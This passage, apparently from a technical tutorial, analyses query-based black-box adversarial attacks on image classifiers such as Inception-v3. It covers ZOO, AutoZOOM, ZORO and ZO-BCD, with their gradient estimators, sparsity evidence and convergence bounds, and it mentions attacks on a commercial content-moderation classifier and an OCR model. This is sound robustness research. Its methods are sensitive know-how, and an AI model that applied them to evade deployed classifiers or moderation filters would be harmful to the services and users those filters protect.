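A method for choosing coordinates also has to do better than a rough gradient estimate, which can be enough to cause misclassification. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, changed every coordinate of 1,000 ImageNet images by 0.05 in a single step. They used the gradient's correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and a random sign for the rest, and Inception-v3 misclassified more than 60% of the images. The step was large, with an L2 length of about 26 before clipping, so an attack with a small distortion may need a better estimate.

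### Importance sampling in ZOO

On larger search spaces, ZOO uses the changes it has already made to the image to choose coordinates without extra queries. Chen and colleagues expected pixels near the main object to matter more than those in the corners, and assumed that the perturbation found so far would show where the important pixels are. Their *importance sampling* uses this perturbation to set the probability of drawing each coordinate.

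1. Take the absolute value of the change made so far to each coordinate.
2. Divide each colour channel into an 8×8 grid of regions and keep only the largest change in each region (*max-pooling*).
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the current search space, so that every coordinate gets a value $u_i$ from its region.
4. Divide by the total, which gives the probabilities $p_i = u_i / \sum_j u_j$.
5. Draw coordinates with these probabilities, and recompute them as the perturbation changes.

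If the largest change is 0.06 in one region and 0.006 in another, the attack draws a coordinate in the first region ten times as often. Because pooling keeps the maximum, a single coordinate that has moved far raises the probability of all its neighbours in the same channel. The channels have separate grids, and on the bagel photograph the changes were largest in red. Chen and colleagues describe updating the probabilities every few iterations, but for the bagel photograph they updated them after every iteration.

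The smallest search space on ImageNet has 32×32 positions in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates. ZOO samples these uniformly so that it searches the whole space. At the start it also has no basis for favouring some coordinates over others, since every change is zero. The bagel attack spent 2,000 iterations at this size and drew each coordinate about 83 times on average. It had not yet succeeded, but the resulting perturbation supplied the first sampling probabilities for the next space, which has 12,288 coordinates. With importance sampling, the attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, rather than at 17,403 without it.

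The size of a change is only a rough guide to the size of a slope. Adam moves a coordinate with a small but steady slope about as far as one with a large slope, so the map partly measures how consistent the slopes have been. The map also depends on how often the attack has drawn each region, so early mistakes can persist. Suppose two regions have equally steep slopes, but the first happens to get twice as many early draws. Its coordinates move about twice as far, so the rule gives it twice the probability, which preserves its lead. A region with no recorded change gets a probability of zero, so the attack never draws it again.

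A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share of each batch of coordinates, say a fifth, uniformly at random. Every region then still has some chance of being sampled and found important, though the sampling favors steep regions slightly less.

### One slope for a group of coordinates

Instead of choosing among coordinates, an attacker can move several together. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, divide the coordinates into random groups and estimate one slope per group. For a group $S$ of $k$ coordinates, let $v_S$ be the direction that raises each of them by 1 and leaves the others alone. The central difference

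$$\hat g_S = \frac{f(x + h v_S) - f(x - h v_S)}{2hk}$$

estimates the average slope in the group, and the attacker uses this value for every member. With groups of eight, a CIFAR-10 image has 384 groups, so one estimate of the whole gradient costs 768 queries instead of 6,144.

Random grouping saves queries but loses information, because slopes with opposite signs cancel within a group. A rough calculation can estimate the loss by assuming that the slopes are independent random numbers centred on zero and that the attacker may change each coordinate by at most a fixed amount, as in FGSM. With groups of $k$ coordinates, moving every coordinate by the sign of its group's average slope then achieves $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the fall in loss that the exact signs would give, or 35% for groups of eight. If the attacker instead uses the same 768 queries on 384 single coordinates and moves only those, the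 fraction is $1/k$, or 12.5%.

When the limit is on L2 distortion instead, both methods achieve $1/\sqrt{k}$, so random grouping loses its advantage. It therefore suits ZOO less well than the attacks of Bhagoji and colleagues, which cap the change to each coordinate. Grouping neighbouring pixels would lose less to cancellation if their slopes tend to have the same sign.

Their other method uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a collection of images varies most. The attacker computes the first $m$ of these directions, $u_1$ to $u_m$, from images similar to the target's training data. A central difference along each direction $u_j$ takes two queries and gives a slope $a_j$, so the gradient estimate $\sum_j a_j u_j$ takes $2m$ queries. The estimate misses any part of the gradient that lies outside these directions. The classifier may not be most sensitive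 to the directions in which photographs vary most, so other attacks apply PCA to the gradients of a substitute model instead.

Bhagoji and colleagues reported success rates close to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for an iterated version of their gradient-estimation attack. They also reported successful attacks on a commercial content-moderation classifier hosted by Clarifai.

### Recovering a few large slopes

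If a few coordinates account for most of the gradient, an attacker can find them without probing each one. For example, there might be eight coordinates, numbered 0 to 7, of which only one has a non-zero slope. The first probe raises all eight by $h$, and the change in the loss divided by $h$ gives the slope, say −3. Each of the next three probes lowers the coordinates whose number has a 1 in the first, second or third binary digit and raises the others. If the three results are +3, −3 and +3, the sign flipped for the first and third digits, so the coordinate is 101 in binary, or 5. This takes four probes instead of eight, and 1,024 coordinates would take only 11.

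When several slopes are large, their contributions add up in every measurement, so the attacker cannot read off the individual slopes directly. *Compressed sensing*, a set of methods from signal processing, can recover them using measurements with random signs. If at most $s$ of the $d$ slopes are nonzero, a constant multiple of $s \log(d/s)$ random measurements contains enough information to recover them. This number grows roughly in proportion to $s$ but only slowly with the size of the image.

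Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) built an optimiser on this idea in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*. ZORO draws its $n$ random directions once, at the start. Each direction $z_i$ has an entry of +1 or −1 for every coordinate. One iteration then goes as follows.

1. It queries the current image and the $n$ images $x + h z_i$.
2. It computes the forward differences $y_i = (f(x + h z_i) - f(x))/h$, each of which is roughly the sum of all slopes with the signs in $z_i$.
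3. It looks for a gradient with at most $s$ non-zero slopes that fits all $n$ measurements as closely as possible.
4. It moves the image against that estimate.
5. It applies any extra penalty or constraint that the attacker has set. A penalty on the number of changed pixels, for example, resets small changes to zero.

The search in step 3 uses no queries. The algorithm, CoSaMP, picks the coordinates whose sign patterns best match the measurements, fits their slopes by least squares and keeps the $s$ largest. It then looks for further coordinates that explain the rest of the measurements, and repeats.

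Real gradients rarely have entries that are exactly zero, so Cai and colleagues also allow *compressible* gradients, whose sorted slopes fall off quickly. Their definition requires the $i$-th largest slope to be at most $i^{-1/p}$ times the length of the gradient, for some $p$ between 0 and 1. This condition is strong, because even with $p$ close to 1, which allows the slowest decay, the ten largest slopes must account for at least 90% of the gradient's squared length, however large the image is.

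ZORO's convergence guarantees do not quite cover attacks on image classifiers, so the case for using it there is mostly empirical. Cai and colleagues prove that ZORO converges for compressible gradients if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, but a network's loss is not convex. Their theorem for non-convex losses assumes exactly sparse gradients and a convex penalty, and a penalty on the number of changed pixels is not convex.

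### The attack on Inception-v3

Cai and colleagues used ZORO to attack 100 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly. They put the problem at 65,536 dimensions, too many to handle at once, so in each iteration ZORO drew 2,000 pixels at random. It then recovered the ten largest gradient components among them from 50 measurements, close to $10 \ln(2{,}000/10) \approx 53$. ZORO therefore still chose its candidate pixels uniformly and used sparse recovery only within that sample. It ran for at most 200 iterations, and the methods it was compared with ran for 1,000 iterations of ten queries each, so every method had about 10,000 queries.

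The table shows the results, along with those of a later method, ZO-BCD. The competing methods are ZO-SCD, which, like ZOO, probes single coordinates; ZO-SGD, which probes random directions; and ZO-AdaMM. Query counts are the mean number of queries up to the first success.

| Method | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | 78% | 57.5 | 2,400 |
| ZO-SGD | 78% | 37.9 | 1,590 |
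| ZO-AdaMM | 81% | 28.2 | 1,720 |
| ZORO | 90% | 21.1 | 2,950 |
| ZO-BCD, all wavelet coefficients | 92% | 14.1 | 2,131 |
| ZO-BCD, large coefficients only | 96% | 13.7 | 1,662 |

ZORO succeeded most often among the first four and had the lowest distortion, but it needed about 70% more queries than ZO-AdaMM to reach its first success. Its lead in success rate was nine images out of 100, and some of that lead may be due to chance. The test does not isolate the effect of sparse recovery, because ZORO also differed from the other methods in the number of queries per step and in its penalty on changed pixels. A cleaner test would give the same 50 measurements to an estimator that does not assume sparsity.

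All these distortions are large compared with the final distortion of 3.4 in ZOO's targeted attack on the bagel. ZORO changed only 0.73% of the pixels, so an L2 distortion of 21.1 means that a typical changed pixel moved by about half the full intensity range or more. The result looks like speckle, which a median filter removes well by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A filter of size 3 restored Inception-v3's correct label on 92% of the successfully attacked images, but also caused it to misclassify 7% of the originals.

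### Blocks, wavelets and thresholds

ZORO also needs a lot of memory and computing time on large problems, because it stores a sign for every coordinate in every measurement. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Cai, Lou and colleagues, 2021) introduces ZO-BCD, which shuffles the coordinates and divides them into $J$ equal blocks. Each iteration picks one block at random and runs sparse recovery inside it. If $s$ slopes in the whole gradient are non-zero, shuffling should put about $s/J$ of them in each block. All blocks can share the same short sign patterns, and one variant makes every pattern a shifted copy of a single one.

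Cai and colleagues applied ZO-BCD to *wavelet coefficients* instead of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a sum of small patterns of different sizes and positions, so changing one coefficient alters a patch of pixels smoothly. They expected the gradient to be even sparser over these coefficients than over pixels. They split the 676,353 coefficients into blocks of 170 and, in each block, recovered ten slopes from 52 measurements.

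These settings rely on sparsity much less than ZORO's did. ZORO used 50 measurements for 2,000 coordinates, one-fortieth as many as probing each coordinate would take, while ZO-BCD uses about a third as many. The theory also gives these settings little support, because its bound on the chance that the large slopes spread evenly over the blocks is meaningless for about 4,000 blocks averaging eight or nine large slopes each. A simple estimate that places the large slopes at random puts more than ten in nearly a quarter of the blocks.

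On 1,000 images, ZO-BCD succeeded more often than ZORO and with less distortion. The figures for the older methods match those from ZORO's test on 100 images and appear to come from it, so the comparison mixes two samples. The best version of ZO-BCD attacked only coefficients whose magnitude in the original image was above 0.05, about a third of the total. It needed 22% fewer queries than the version that attacked all of them. Like ZOO's importance sampling, this selection requires no extra queries, but it is based on the original image, so the attack's early steps cannot influence it.

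Later work turned from sparse gradients to sparse perturbations. In *hard-thresholding*, the optimiser takes a step, then sets all but the $k$ largest entries of the solution to zero. Removing these entries can move the solution further from the best one, and errors in the estimated gradient make this worse. Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues (2024), in *New Insight of Variance Reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding*, explain that an earlier method was guaranteed to converge only if it used at least a certain number of random directions per step. For 3,072 coordinates and a solution with 30 non-zero entries, that minimum is more than 2,000 when each direction is a single coordinate, even under the best conditions.

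Yuan and colleagues remove the minimum for losses that average over $N$ terms, such as one perturbation that must fool $N$ images. The method remembers an earlier gradient estimate $a_j$ for each term. It then draws one term $i$, makes a new estimate $\hat g_i$, and uses

$$\hat g = \hat g_i - a_i + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j$$

The stored estimates cancel much of the variance caused by sampling one term at a time. For a single image with a single loss, $N = 1$ and the last two terms cancel exactly, so storing them has no effect. The theory also assumes the loss is shaped like a convex bowl when only a few coordinates change, which may not hold for an image classifier.

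### Are the gradients sparse?

Ilyas and colleagues considered compressed sensing for attacks in 2018 but rejected it because, to their knowledge, loss gradients are not sparse enough. To test this, they computed exact gradients of Inception-v3 on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, sorted the components of each gradient by size, and measured how much of its L2 weight was in the largest $k$. They found no significant sparsity in the pixel basis, a wavelet basis or a PCA basis, but noted that the gradients might still be sparse in another basis.

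The PCA result is also relevant to the method of Bhagoji and colleagues, which uses the first $k$ principal components. The gradient's $k$ largest components in the PCA basis hold at least as much of it as any $k$ components chosen in advance. If they hold little of the gradient, so do the first $k$ principal components.

Cai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for ZORO. They computed gradients at 100 random points of an ImageNet attack, sorted the components by size and found that the sizes fell off quickly. But they measured this in a randomly selected subspace of 1,000 dimensions, not on the full gradient.

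If that subspace consists of random pixels, as in their attack, it is a fair sample of typical slopes but contains few of the largest. A random 1,000 of the 268,203 coordinates include on average only about four of the 1,000 steepest. The sample can therefore show that slopes vary a lot in size, but not that a handful dominate the whole image. Ten dominant slopes in the sample would correspond to about 2,700 in the full gradient, and recovering those together would take roughly 12,000 measurements, more than ZORO is allowed for its entire attack.

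A falling curve is also weak evidence by itself, because any list of random numbers falls when sorted from largest to smallest. A set of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is not sparse in any useful sense, yet the largest is typically more than a thousand times the smallest in magnitude. The top ten hold only about 8% of the total squared length, while Cai and colleagues' own definition of compressibility requires at least 90%. Ilyas and colleagues measured the share held by the largest components, which is the better test.

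The choice of basis does not explain the disagreement, since Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in pixels either. The basis might matter for ZO-BCD, which used the db45 wavelet where they used db4, but its tests measured how well the attack worked, not how sparse the gradient was. One of those tests gives some evidence against sparsity. When Cai and colleagues raised the assumed number of large slopes from 1% to 10% of all coefficients, the mean distortion fell from 22.6 to 13.1. If 1% of the coefficients had held nearly all of the gradient, recovering more should have helped little, although the larger setting also used more measurements per step.

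On current evidence, the full gradient of Inception-v3 is probably not sparse enough for ZORO's theory to apply. The attack can still succeed, because estimating a few slopes correctly at each step is often enough to lower the loss. The gradient may also become less sparse during a run, since Cai and colleagues found that gradients are less compressible near the optimum.

A tester who has the weights can check whether a few coordinates account for most of the gradient by computing exact gradients at several points along an attack and adding up the squares of the largest components. Without the weights, the tester can leave a few random measurements out of the recovery and see how well the recovered gradient predicts them. If the prediction errors are about as large as the measurements themselves, the recovered coordinates account for little of the gradient.

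## Estimating the gradient along random directions

ZORO changes many coordinates in each probe and then calculates how much each one contributed. AutoZOOM changes every coordinate at once and multiplies the probe direction by the slope measured along it. It uses the result as a rough estimate of the whole gradient, without calculating each coordinate's contribution separately.

1. The attack draws $d$ numbers from a normal distribution and divides them by the length of the vector they form. This gives a direction $u$ of length 1, with every direction equally likely.
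2. It queries the model at $x$ and at $x + hu$ and computes the loss for each.
3. It computes the slope along $u$, which is $s = (f(x + hu) - f(x))/h$.
4. It returns $b\,s\,u$, where $b$ is a scaling factor that the attacker chooses.

A single estimate is very rough, so the attacker can average over $q$ independent directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{b}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} s_j u_j$$

In an example with a four-coordinate image, the true gradient is (4, 2, −1, 1). The slope along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) is 3, so with $b = 1$ the estimate is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), whose third entry has the wrong sign. The slope along (½, −½, −½, ½) is 2, which contributes (1, −1, −1, 1). This has the correct third entry but the wrong sign in the second. The slopes along (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½) are 3 and 0.

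These four directions are perpendicular, and their contributions add up to exactly (4, 2, −1, 1). The sum is four times the average, so an average needs the factor $b = d$ to have the right size. Random directions are not quite perpendicular, so they give the exact gradient only on average over many draws.

### Forward or symmetric probes, sphere or Gaussian directions

The forward version above needs $q + 1$ queries, because all directions share the query at $x$. A symmetric version queries $x + hu$ and $x - hu$ for each direction, so it needs $2q$. For single coordinates, the second query removed an error caused by curvature. With random directions, that error averages out even without the second query, because it is the same for $u$ and $-u$ but multiplies vectors that point in opposite directions.

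Berahas and colleagues show that both versions have the same average when the scaling is unbiased, namely the gradient of a smoothed loss that replaces $f(x)$ with its mean over a small ball around $x$. The symmetric version therefore reduces the scatter of the estimates but not this bias, which only a smaller probe step can remove. Using more directions does not remove the bias either, as Liu and Chen (2018) point out in *Zeroth-Order Optimization and Its Application to Adversarial Machine Learning*.

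If the loss is nearly linear over the distance $h$, the forward and symmetric versions measure the same slope, but the forward version can probe almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries (99 instead of 50 for 100 queries). At $q = 1$ both versions use two queries, but one of the forward version's queries is at the current image and so shows whether the attack has succeeded. The symmetric version needs an extra query to check this.

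Attackers can also skip the division in step 1 and use the normal draws directly. The length of the resulting *Gaussian* direction is close to $\sqrt{d}$, typically within about 0.14% on an ImageNet image. A Gaussian direction with step $h$ therefore works almost exactly like a unit direction with step $h\sqrt{d}$, and its estimate has the right average size without the factor $d$. Natural evolution strategies, a closely related method, combine Gaussian directions with symmetric probes. Liu and Chen prefer unit directions because their length is bounded, but on images the difference in accuracy is negligible. For a linear loss, Berahas and colleagues find a mean relative squared error of $(d+1)/q$ with Gaussian directions, compared with $(d-1)/q$ for unit directions.

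Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, chose Gaussian directions for a practical reason. Their target, the text-reading model DeepSeek-OCR, received each image as a compressed file with 8-bit pixels, which can erase very small changes. A unit direction spreads its length over so many pixels that each one barely moves. A larger $h$ would solve this equally well. (In their pilot, none of the nine completed untargeted attacks reached the preset threshold for success, so the wider probes may not have been enough.)

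### The error for a locally linear loss

If the loss is linear over the distance $h$ and its true gradient is $g$, the slope along $u$ is the inner product $u \cdot g$. The squares of the $d$ entries of $u$ add to 1 and no direction is more likely than another, so the squared component of $u$ along any fixed direction averages $1/d$.

The component of a single estimate $b\,(u \cdot g)\,u$ along the gradient averages $b/d$ times the gradient's length. The components perpendicular to the gradient cancel on average, because for every $u$ there is an equally likely direction with the same component along $g$ and the opposite perpendicular component. The average estimate is therefore $(b/d)\,g$, so the estimator is unbiased when $b = d$. The squared length of one estimate is $b^2 (u \cdot g)^2$, which averages $b^2\|g\|^2/d$.

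The squared length of an average of $q$ estimates is a sum over all pairs. A share $1/q$ of the pairs match an estimate with itself and contribute $b^2\|g\|^2/d$. The other pairs match two independent estimates, whose inner product averages $b^2\|g\|^2/d^2$. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{b^2 (q + d - 1)}{q d^2}\,\|g\|^2$$

and the mean squared error, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is

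$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = 1 - \frac{2b}{d} + \frac{b^2 (q + d - 1)}{q d^2}$$

With the unbiased choice $b = d$, this comes to $(d-1)/q$. For one direction on an ImageNet image, the error is typically about 518 times as long as the gradient itself. The factor that minimises the error is

$$b = \frac{qd}{q + d - 1}, \qquad \text{which leaves an error of} \qquad \frac{d-1}{q+d-1}$$

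For small $q$ this is just below 1. The best $b$ avoids the enormous error mainly by making the estimate very short.

An attack depends more on the estimate's direction, which $b$ does not affect. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Dividing the square of the average inner product by the two mean squared lengths gives an effective squared cosine of

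$$\frac{q}{q + d - 1}$$

For $q = 1$, this is exactly the mean squared cosine. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) derive an equivalent result in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. They measure an estimator's error after rescaling the estimate optimally, because attacks usually normalise the gradient. For uniformly random directions, their formula reduces to $(d-1)/(q+d-1)$, which is one minus the squared cosine.

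| Coordinates $d$ | Directions $q$ | Error at $b = d$ | Best $b$ | Error at best $b$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268,203 | 1 | 268,202 | 1 | 0.999996 | 0.0019 |
| 268,203 | 100 | 2,682 | 99.96 | 0.9996 | 0.019 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 3,071 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.018 |
| 3,072 | 100 | 30.7 | 96.9 | 0.968 | 0.18 |

A CIFAR-10 image and the smallest space that ZOO searches on ImageNet both have 3,072 coordinates. In a space of that size, a gradient estimate from one random direction has nearly the same cosine similarity to the true gradient as an estimate from 100 directions on a full ImageNet image.

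Random directions are poor for estimating a gradient accurately. Berahas and colleagues simulated a linear function of 32 variables, for which 32 forward differences along the coordinates recover the gradient exactly. With 128 Gaussian directions, the error was less than half the gradient's length only about half the time. They conclude that random directions have no advantage for standard algorithms that need accurate gradients. AutoZOOM relies on attacks being able to succeed with much less accurate gradients.

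### Are random directions better than random coordinates?

Random directions are no better than random coordinates when measured by the mean squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient. The square of a randomly chosen coordinate's slope averages $\|g\|^2/d$, so an estimate from one coordinate has a mean squared cosine of $1/d$, the same as for one random direction. A random direction is more dependable when a few coordinates have most of the slope, because a random coordinate then usually has little or no slope.

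Yet in the MNIST test with different starting constants, ZOO needed 14 to 22 times as many queries as AutoZOOM to reach its first success. Forward differences can explain a factor of about two at most, and at $q = 1$ they don't reduce the number of queries. Much of the remaining gap may come from how far each attack moves per query. Tu and colleagues gave both attacks the same initial Adam step size, 0.002. ZOO uses 256 queries to move 128 coordinates by up to about 0.002 each, while AutoZOOM's first update moves every coordinate by that amount after two queries. A fairer test of the estimators would tune the step size separately for each attack.

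AutoZOOM's long steps are mostly perpendicular to the gradient, which adds distortion. On MNIST with a starting constant of 0.1, its mean distortion per pixel at first success was 0.00451, against 0.00350 for ZOO. With a starting constant of 10, however, AutoZOOM's distortion was slightly lower than ZOO's.

### AutoZOOM's error bound

Tu and colleagues support their estimator with a theorem that does not require the loss to be linear. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. With $\beta$ for the probe step and the terms collected, Theorem 1 states that

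$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 \le 4\left(1 - \frac{2b}{d} + \frac{b^2 (2q + d)}{q d^2}\right)\|g\|^2 + \left(2 + \frac{1}{q}\right) b^2 \beta^2 L^2$$

The last term covers the curvature of the loss and shrinks with the probe step. Tu and colleagues therefore choose $b$ to minimise the bracket, which gives

$$b^* = \frac{dq}{2q + d}$$

When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, this value is close to $q$, and AutoZOOM sets $b = q$. The factor $b$ then cancels the division by $q$, so the estimate is the sum of the $s_j u_j$.

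The bracket matches the exact error for a linear loss, except that it has $2q + d$ in place of $q + d - 1$. This difference and the factor of 4 in front come from inequalities in the proof that simplify the algebra but loosen the bound. For small $q$ the two formulas give the same best $b$, so AutoZOOM's choice is close to optimal by this measure.

However, the theorem does not show that the estimate is useful. At $b^*$ the bracket equals $(d+q)/(d+2q)$, which is always more than ½, so the bound on the relative squared error is always above 2. With $b = q$ and few directions, the bound is about 4. Returning the zero vector requires no queries and gives a relative squared error of exactly 1. Even by the exact calculation, the error of AutoZOOM's single-direction estimate on a full ImageNet image is only about four parts in a million below 1.

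The estimate's direction is a better reason to use it. For a linear loss, the inner product of a single estimate with the gradient is $b\,(u \cdot g)^2$, which is never negative. A step against the estimate therefore never raises the loss, and lowers it unless $u$ is perpendicular to the gradient. The same is true of an average of such estimates. The zero vector has nearly the same squared error but gives the attack no direction to move in.

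Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attack can succeed even when the cosine is small. One of their baselines used 50 random directions per step in the full image space, without another model to guide it. It made Inception-v3 misclassify 97.7% of 1,000 ImageNet images within 10,000 queries and an L2 distortion of about 16.4. Successful attacks took 1,309 queries on average, or about 26 steps, and the formula gives a cosine of about 0.014 for each step.

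Each step had a length of 2 before any correction for the distortion limit. If the gradient had stayed constant, 26 steps would have moved the image about 10 in total but only about 0.7 along the gradient. Nearly all the distortion would have been perpendicular to the gradient, so an attack like this needs a large distortion limit.

### Does the scaling factor matter?

In plain gradient descent, the attacker subtracts $\eta \hat g$ from the image, where $\eta$ is the step size. Doubling $b$ has the same effect as doubling $\eta$, so only the product $b\eta$ affects the update. An attacker who switches from $b = 1$ to $b = d$ must divide the step size by $d$ to get the same attack. The value of $b$ has no effect on methods that normalise the estimate to a fixed length or use only its signs.

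AutoZOOM uses Adam, which also largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient estimate. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), the paper that introduced the optimiser, shows why. Multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies both the running average of the gradients and the square root of the running average of their squares by that constant. The update divides the first by the second, so the constant cancels. The cancellation is not exact because Adam adds a small number, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator. That number is negligible in the bagel example, where a typical entry of the estimate would be around 0.0001 even with $b = 1$ on the full image.

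*Unit Scaling* (2023) adds the condition that the factor must stay the same over all steps. AutoZOOM's factor changes with $q$, because $b = q$. But AutoZOOM clears Adam's averages at the first success, which is also when it raises $q$, so estimates with the old scale do not affect later steps. The choice of $b$ therefore has almost no effect on the attack that Tu and colleagues ran. A tester who uses Adam also need not worry about a stray constant factor in a borrowed formula, such as the extra 2 in the denominator of Liu and Chen's printed forward difference.

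The scale does matter if the attacker adds an exact gradient to the estimated one. The attacker can compute the gradient of the squared distortion, $2(x - x_0)$, without a query, and so could estimate the gradient of the hinge term alone. With $b = 1$, the estimated part would have on average only $1/d$ of its true size, and would barely counteract the distortion term, which moves the image back towards the original. Setting $b = d$ or raising the constant $c$ would compensate for this.

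### The probe step

Tu and colleagues set the probe step to $1/d$, which makes the curvature term in their bound very small. On a full ImageNet image, this rule would give a step of 0.0000037, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic. In the bagel example, the slope along a random unit direction would typically be about 0.07, the same as for a single pixel, so one probe would change the loss by about 0.00000025. Near the starting loss of 120, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0000076 apart, so the two losses would usually round to the same number, giving an estimated slope of zero.

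The rule is safer in a smaller search space. With 3,072 coordinates, the step is 0.00033. If the gradient were as long as the bagel image's, one probe would typically change the loss by about 0.0002, which is 27 times the gap between neighbouring representable numbers.

For unit directions, the step should grow with the number of coordinates, because it is spread across all of them. Berahas and colleagues recommend a forward step of $\sqrt{d\epsilon/L}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in a computed loss. Cheng and colleagues use $0.0001\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.05 for Inception-v3 and changes a typical pixel by 0.0001, the same as ZOO's step. A tester who probes random directions on full-size images should start with a step proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ instead of a step of $1/d$.

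### More directions after the first success

AutoZOOM changes the number of directions during the attack. It starts with $q = 1$, which requires the fewest queries per estimate, and keeps this setting until the image first fools the model. It can then raise $q$ to get more accurate estimates while it reduces the distortion. On ImageNet, Tu and colleagues found that values above 1 lowered the final distortion, but the gains levelled off at $q = 4$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeted attacks with $q = 1$ throughout reached about the same distortion as ZOO.

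The shared query may explain part of the levelling off. For small $q$, the squared cosine is about $q/d$, and estimating the gradient takes $q + 1$ queries. The squared cosine per query is therefore 50% of its maximum at $q = 1$, 80% at $q = 4$ and 91% at $q = 10$, so using more than four directions gains little.

Adam's running average also reduces the noise in the gradient estimates, as a larger $q$ would. With the usual weight of 0.9 on the past, it has about the same variance as a plain average of 19 estimates. As long as the gradient changes little over that many iterations, this raises the cosine with the true gradient about fourfold without extra queries. An attack without such an average gains more from a larger $q$.

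By the same arithmetic, four directions give 60% more squared cosine per query than one, so $q = 1$ may not be the best setting before the first success. However, with $q = 1$ the attack updates the image more often and checks for success after every two queries. Cheng and colleagues' baseline with 50 directions succeeded more often than AutoZOOM, and with fewer queries, on all three networks they tested. That comparison is not conclusive, because their attack only has to stay within a fixed distortion limit, while AutoZOOM is also designed to minimise distortion.

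After the first success, an attacker can skip some of the estimation. While the hinge is at zero, the loss consists only of the squared distortion, whose gradient the attacker can compute exactly without queries. The attacker can follow this gradient back towards the original and use queries only to check that the image still fools the model. When the image stops fooling the model, the hinge becomes positive again and the attacker has to go back to estimating the gradient along random directions.

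## How estimator variance limits progress

On a full ImageNet image, an estimate from one random direction has a cosine of about 0.002 with the true gradient. How much this slows an attack depends on how far the attack can safely move at each step. Suppose that the gradient $g$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. If the attacker moves a distance $\eta$ against an estimate at an angle $\theta$ to the gradient, the loss falls by at least

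$$\eta\,\|g\|\cos\theta - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}$$

The first term is the fall along a straight slope, and the second is the most that curvature can take back. The best step length is $\eta = \|g\|\cos\theta / L$, which guarantees a decrease of

$$\frac{\|g\|^2 \cos^2\theta}{2L}$$

A step along an estimate at angle $\theta$ to the exact gradient guarantees only $\cos^2\theta$ times as much progress as a step along the exact gradient. The cosine is squared because the slope is gentler along a poor estimate and the step must also be shorter.

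A random direction and a randomly chosen coordinate both have a mean squared cosine of $1/d$ with the gradient, so both depend on the dimension. The table shows what an attacker gains per query in a space of 3,072 coordinates, if the loss is linear over the probe step. The last column is the squared cosine divided by the number of queries and multiplied by $d$.

| Estimate | Queries | Squared cosine | Progress per query, times $d$ |
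|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random direction | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |
| 4 random directions | 5 | 0.0013 | 0.80 |
| 55 random directions | 56 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| 3,072 random directions | 3,073 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All 3,072 coordinates, forward differences | 3,073 | 1 | 1.00 |

The best number of independent directions is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 here. With many more, the directions overlap and measure some of the same slopes again. No row exceeds 1, so matching the guaranteed decrease of 100 exact gradient steps takes at least about 307,000 queries in this space, and 27 million on a full ImageNet image.

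This calculation uses the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, a random direction mostly misses them and the attacker can take longer steps. The sum of the curvatures over $d$ perpendicular directions, divided by the largest curvature, then roughly replaces $d$. Between the kinks of a ReLU network, however, the only curvature in ZOO's loss comes from the squared distortion and is the same in every direction, so this ratio is still $d$.

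### Convergence rates and lower bounds

Adding up the guaranteed decreases gives a convergence rate. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Over $T$ steps along single random directions, the total expected decrease cannot exceed $\Delta$, so the mean squared length of the gradient over those steps is at most $2dL\Delta/T$. Reducing the gradient's length to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes up to $2dL\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ steps, $d$ times as many as with exact gradients.

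The published results have the same factor. The table gives the order of the number of steps, without constants or logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error in the loss for the convex results and the length of the gradient for the non-convex ones.

| Result | Assumptions about the loss | Steps, random directions | Steps, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov and Spokoiny | Convex, smooth | $d/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
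| Nesterov and Spokoiny | Non-convex, smooth | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ghadimi and Lan | Non-convex, smooth, noisy values | $d/\varepsilon^2 + d\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Duchi and colleagues | Convex, bounded slopes, noisy values | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

*Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) proves convergence rates for a method that, with an unbiased gradient estimate, needs a step size about $d$ times smaller than gradient descent does. Berahas and colleagues point out that this is why the method takes about $d$ times as many iterations. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) allows for random noise, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noisy gradient. An ordinary classifier returns the same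 scores each time it is given the same image, so the second term of the paper's bound, which depends on $\sigma$, matters mainly when a defence adds randomness.

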